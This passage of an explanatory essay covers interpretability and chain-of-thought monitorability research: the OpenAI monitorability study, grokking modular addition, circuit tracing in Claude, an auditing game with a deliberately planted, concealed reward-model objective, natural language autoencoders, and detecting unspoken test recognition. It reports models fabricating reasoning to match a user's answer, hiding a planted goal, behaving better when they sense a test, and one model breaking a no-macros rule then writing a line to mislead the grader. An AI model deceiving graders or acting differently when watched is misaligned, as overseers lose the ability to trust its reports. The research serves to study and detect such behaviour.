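OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In the reply, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI also agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. The public statements don't settle why the researchers lost their jobs. Both sides publicly accept the goal of preserving monitorability, but neither the letter nor the reply, as reported, sets a level that a company must keep.

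### OpenAI's November study

On 10 November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They measured two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the one it writes. According to Inc. Russia, the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

Models could do more without writing when they had a lower perplexity after their initial training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

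perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, and a probability of 1/4 gives a perplexity of 4. The main purpose of initial training is to lower perplexity, so ordinary progress makes written reasoning less necessary. Some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text could increase control over the chain of thought.

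Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect. A model that can change its written reasoning on request doesn't necessarily do so to deceive anyone. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

The study supports both Pachocki's view that the problem would exist without any change of architecture and the critics' view that architecture can make it worse. If the standard Kokotajlo wants were a limit on depth, it would stop companies from adding loops indefinitely, but it would not stop a model of fixed depth from learning to do more between one token and the next. A limit on what a model can do with its written reasoning switched off would cover both, though companies might have to hold back general progress to meet it. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring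 "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it gave no figure for that limit.

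## Translating a network's internal states into human terms

The vectors inside a neural network look meaningless to a person, but researchers have worked out what some of them stand for. They have had the most success with addition, because the task is simple and anyone can check the answer.

### Addition on a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers the way a clock does, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. The network's numbers started again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gave 150 − 113 = 37. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

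The network quickly got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not been trained on, as if it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to almost 100 per cent. By then it must have learned a general method, and Nanda and colleagues studied its weights to identify the method.

It works like turning a dial with 113 marks. Each step turns the hand by 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. Turning it 100 steps and then 50 more moves it 477.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 117.9 degrees, and that is where mark 37 sits. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of an angle, which give the position of the hand's tip. To combine two turns, it uses identities from school trigonometry:

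cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

Here w is the angle of one step. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. On the dial just described, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network avoids this by using five dials, whose hands turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far with each step, and adding up the scores. If all five dials counted equally, the scores for 100 + 50 would be:

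| Dial | Score for 37 (correct) | Score for 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 |

To check that the network used this method, the researchers removed the five frequencies from its calculations, and its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies improved its performance slightly. A formula made of five cosines also accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's more than 1.4 million scores.

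Hardly anyone adds numbers the way this network did, but a person who knows trigonometry can follow each step and see why it works even for pairs that nobody has tested. The method was easier to understand because the network was tiny and mathematicians already had a theory of waves that could describe it.

Knowing the method also let the researchers trace how it developed, which they could not see from test scores. They went back through the training and measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies. The general method had been developing gradually while the test score was still poor, and the score jumped only as the memorized answers faded.

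An explanation of one network may not apply to another. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in a very different, image-generating network. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn a different mechanism for the same task.

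### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. To find the routes, Anthropic's researchers broke the model's activations into features, each of which responds to something recognizable, such as a number that ends in 6. They then traced how the features affected each other and the answer.

One route estimated that the total was near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct total. This method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true total.

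The model's explanation that it had carried the 1 describes a correct way to add the numbers, but not the one it used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

The difference would matter to an engineer debugging the model. Suppose the rough estimate came out at 89. The closest number ending in 5 would then be 85, which is also what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry the 1. An engineer who believed the model's explanation would look for a fault in the carrying, although the model doesn't carry and the fault is in the estimate.

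Correcting the model's addition could also cause errors in other tasks, because the model uses the same features for them. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 of the journal appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995.

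The same tools can sometimes reveal that written reasoning is made up. In one problem, the model had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate. The user said they had got 4. The researchers found that the model worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When they changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning led to the new one.

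But the method is slow and incomplete. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand what the tools showed for a prompt of only tens of words, and that the tools captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a fault in a model without knowing what to look for. The researchers planted an objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

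The objective was to earn high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. The model also began to act on biases that this training had left out, such as a supposed bias towards poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. This suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits.

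Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The successful teams searched the data, tried prompts meant to expose the objective, and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of features and represents each vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers infer what a feature means from the texts in which it is most active.

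The result shows that the additional access helped, but not whether the weights or the data mattered more. Later work suggests that the data did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents, but they failed with one trained on text without them. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a way to search the training data.

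That is a serious limitation, because there may be no document that describes a real fault. Marks and colleagues had written the answer into the data in plain English. If a model picks up an objective by accident, from being rewarded for many small things, the data might contain nothing so obvious.

### From vector to sentence and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, developed a method that describes a vector in ordinary English. They call it a natural language autoencoder, and it uses three copies of the language model:

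1. The first copy reads a text without any further training, and the researchers take one vector from its middle or later layers.
2. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives this vector in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector.

Nobody knows the correct description of a vector, so the researchers could not train the verbalizer on right answers. Instead, they measured how far the rebuilt vector ĥ was from the original h:

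error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

For example, if h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Real vectors have thousands of entries. The training program rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error, and adjusts the reconstructor to rebuild vectors more accurately. The reasoning is that if another model can rebuild the vector from a description, the description must contain much of what was in the vector.

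Training both copies from scratch didn't work because the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on another Claude model's summaries of short texts. The rebuilt vectors then accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the originals. Further training raised the figure to between 60 and 80 per cent.

The two copies could in principle have developed a private code, in which odd word choices carried information that no reader would notice. To test this, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The rebuilt vectors became only slightly less accurate, so most of the information in the descriptions seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

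Another experiment tested whether a description matched something that influenced the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". By the end of that line, the descriptions already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in one description to a mouse, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's own vector. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

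### Using the descriptions to find faults

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions of its internal states had mentioned Russian long before the reply began. They suggested that the model had assumed, on very slight evidence, that the user was a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

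Here the descriptions helped locate a fault that people had already detected. They gave the researchers a specific suspicion to check in the data, but they did not prove the cause.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried their method on the model with the planted objective. They trained the natural language autoencoder only on general text, without the invented documents, and had AI agents look for the objective. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agents found it in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when they had the autoencoder's descriptions and in less than 3 per cent when they did not, even with other tools for examining the model. Sparse autoencoders didn't help because they revealed features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the objective behind them.

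This is an advance over methods that depended on the training data, although the agents still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The descriptions mainly helped the agents connect a habit they had already noticed to its cause, and did little to help them find more of the model's odd habits. The choice of layer also mattered, as descriptions of vectors from a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never the idea of reward models.

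When the agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, they did well without any descriptions. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they spent most of their time on examples from the later stages, where they expected the problem to be.

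### Recognizing a test without writing it down

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Developers usually notice this only when the model mentions the test in its written reasoning. For example, OpenAI's correction for GPT-6 Astra excluded only cases in which the model had written that it suspected a test.

While testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for cases where the model recognized a test without saying so in writing. In one simulated scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, the model declined to blackmail him and did not mention a test in its reasoning. However, a description of one of its internal vectors included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

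The researchers then measured how often this happened across 16 evaluations. From each transcript they took the vectors at 50 random points in the model's response, generated a description of each, and had a language model judge whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts showed signs that the model recognised a test. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in what it wrote.

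Anthropic reports a rate of 16 per cent on a test of whether the model would do something destructive while programming, such as deleting important files. The rate was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and below 1 per cent in real conversations with users who had agreed to the use of their data.

The low rate in real conversations is important because the method has many chances to produce a false alarm in each transcript. If one description in 200 wrongly mentioned a test, a transcript with 50 descriptions would have a 22 per cent chance of being counted (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). False alarms must be much rarer than one in 200 descriptions in ordinary conversations, though they might be more common in texts that look like exam questions.

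Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed how much the situation resembled a test. When they made the prompts for 11 evaluations more realistic, the measured rate fell or stayed the same in every case. Adding a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate. These checks are good evidence that the descriptions respond to test recognition. They don't show that the percentages are accurate, because the choice of 50 points was arbitrary. On the blackmail evaluation, the model mentioned the test in writing more often than the descriptions did, so the method must have missed some cases.

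There is evidence that recognizing a test can change a model's behaviour. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' written reasoning. Removing the models' remarks about being tested increased how often they took covert actions, and adding such remarks reduced it.

The descriptions can also reveal an attempt to deceive a grader. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, used a macro in a training task that forbade macros, then added a line to its program stating that it had not used one. The model did not mention this in its written reasoning, but the line appeared in the descriptions as a way to mislead whoever checked the work.

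### The words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a faster way to read vectors that produces a list of words instead of a paragraph. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the method, which aims to find the part of a vector that a model could put into words if asked.

The method measures what happens to a model's later output when a vector changes slightly. Suppose that moving a vector by 0.1 in some direction raises the model's score for the word "soccer" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The effect per unit is 3 in the first text and 1 in the second, or 2 on average. Gurnee and colleagues averaged such effects over 1,000 texts and over all later positions in each text:

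J = average of ∂(vector in the final layer) / ∂(vector in this layer)

J is a table of numbers that converts a vector from one layer into its average effect on the final layer. The model's own last step then turns this effect into a score for each word. Averaging removes effects that occur in only one text, so the scores show which words the vector generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers who read the numbers 30, 40 and 70 from the internal vectors of latent reasoning models also matched vectors to words, but without this correction for changes between layers.

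In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As the model copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number appeared in the model's output.

They also tested whether the words found by the lens influenced what the model later reported. They asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered that it had thought of rugby. To test whether other parts of a vector could have the same effect, they split the vectors for many concepts into the part the lens could describe and the rest.

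| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new word reached the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The lens's own direction for the word | 88% |
| The part of the concept's vector that the lens could describe | 59% |
| Everything else in the concept's vector | 5% |

The part that the lens could describe made up 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in these vectors, yet it determined most of what the model could report. Anthropic says that when researchers stopped the model from using this part of its activations, it still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts but lost more complex abilities.

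### What the lens leaves unreadable

The part of a model's activations that the lens could read never accounted for more than 10 per cent of their total variation. The lens also produced mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. A plan that takes a sentence to describe may appear as a few loosely related words, and the reader has to guess how they fit together.

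The model clearly uses some of the information that the lens misses. The researchers gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, so it had used the grammatical rule, but the lens never showed the word "adjective". When they asked what part of speech came next, the lens showed the word while the model was reading the same passage.

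How much the unexplained variation in a model's activations matters depends on the fault. If a model has to use the readable part of its activations to carry out a complicated plan, reading that part may be enough to catch the plan, even with 90 per cent of the variation unexplained. A simple habit may never appear in the readable part. Anthropic traced one recommendation, to put chocolate in soup, in the model with the planted objective. The features for reward-model biases contributed, but paths that did not involve them contributed more, so the model had apparently learned to recommend chocolate partly as a habit.

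The lens can also make behavioural tests more informative. During safety evaluations, it sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues found that removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. Testers can therefore try this instead of making their scenarios more realistic, though it may also change the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the test.

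The same research led to a possible repair, in which Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without interruptions, and the lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity". Removing those representations largely undid the improvement. This is better evidence of why the repair worked than a higher test score alone would be, because the researchers tested the suspected cause by changing it.

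Gurnee and colleagues compare the readable part to a theory of consciousness in neuroscience but take no position on whether models have experiences. *J-Space*, an independent explanation that reproduces a small example on an open model, notes that the findings don't show whether models do.

### Whether a fluent translation is a true one

A natural language autoencoder can write a clear and confident description that is wrong. The Decoder reports that the autoencoder's statements about a text's general topic were correct about 64 per cent of the time, but its statements about specific details, such as quotations and numbers, only 24 per cent. For the carrot couplet, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text.

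Anyone can catch such errors by comparing the description with the text the model read. Statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to check because there is nothing to compare them with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true statements about a text were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring vectors, so they rely on repeated themes rather than single claims. But they showed this only for statements about the text, and it may not hold for statements about reasoning.

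The verbalizer is also a neural network that nobody fully understands, and it may add plausible conclusions to what the vector contains. A low reconstruction error does not rule this out, because a description can be good enough to rebuild most of a vector and still include false statements. The researchers found that deleting a true statement increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to identify which statements were false.

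The researchers therefore checked their findings in other ways. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate analysis of the model's features confirmed this and showed that the early answer had influenced the output more than the tool's result had.

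Some vectors may contain information that no description can convey. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a planted backdoor, whose trigger the model may be unable to describe even when researchers can detect it by other means. The 20 to 40 per cent of variation that the rebuilt vectors do not capture could be unimportant, or it could include such information.

A description of a vector's contents also leaves out how the network uses them. For the network that adds on dials, a description might mention the two numbers and their total, but it would not reveal the trigonometry the network uses to add them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their method cannot show which algorithm a model follows. An engineer would need to know the algorithm to predict which sums might go wrong.

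Simpler tools are sometimes better. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests. Probes, like those researchers used on AlphaZero, also take little compute to run. However, researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should detect and collect examples of it. Nobody investigating the Russian replies would have thought to train a probe for badly translated training data. A natural language autoencoder is more useful for suggesting what to look for, and a probe is more useful for monitoring it afterwards.

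The computation required also limits the use of descriptions. Describing every position in a transcript of 10,000 tokens would take 5 million tokens, at 500 tokens for each vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical, and say that the method takes too much computation to monitor a model throughout its training. Anthropic did most of this research on its own models, but it has released the code and trained versions for several open models, so outsiders can test the method.

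### New words for machine concepts

All these methods translate internal states into words people already have. If a model uses a concept that no existing word fits, the translation will be vague or misleading. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim therefore proposed in 2025 that people and machines should share new words. A new word could stand for a machine concept people need to learn, or for a human concept they want to teach a machine.

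In one demonstration, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained their vectors. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. This shows that a new word can give people a precise way to instruct a model. But people already understand length and variety, so the demonstration doesn't show that they can learn an unfamiliar concept from a machine.

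Chess grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's examples offer some evidence that people can learn a network's concepts, even without names for them. A name would make it easier to discuss a concept, record it and search for it in other cases. However, engineers could not learn a new word for each of a model's many features, and they might have to start again with the next model. They would also need to check that they had understood each word correctly, for example by judging where the concept applies in new cases and comparing their answers with the model's activations.
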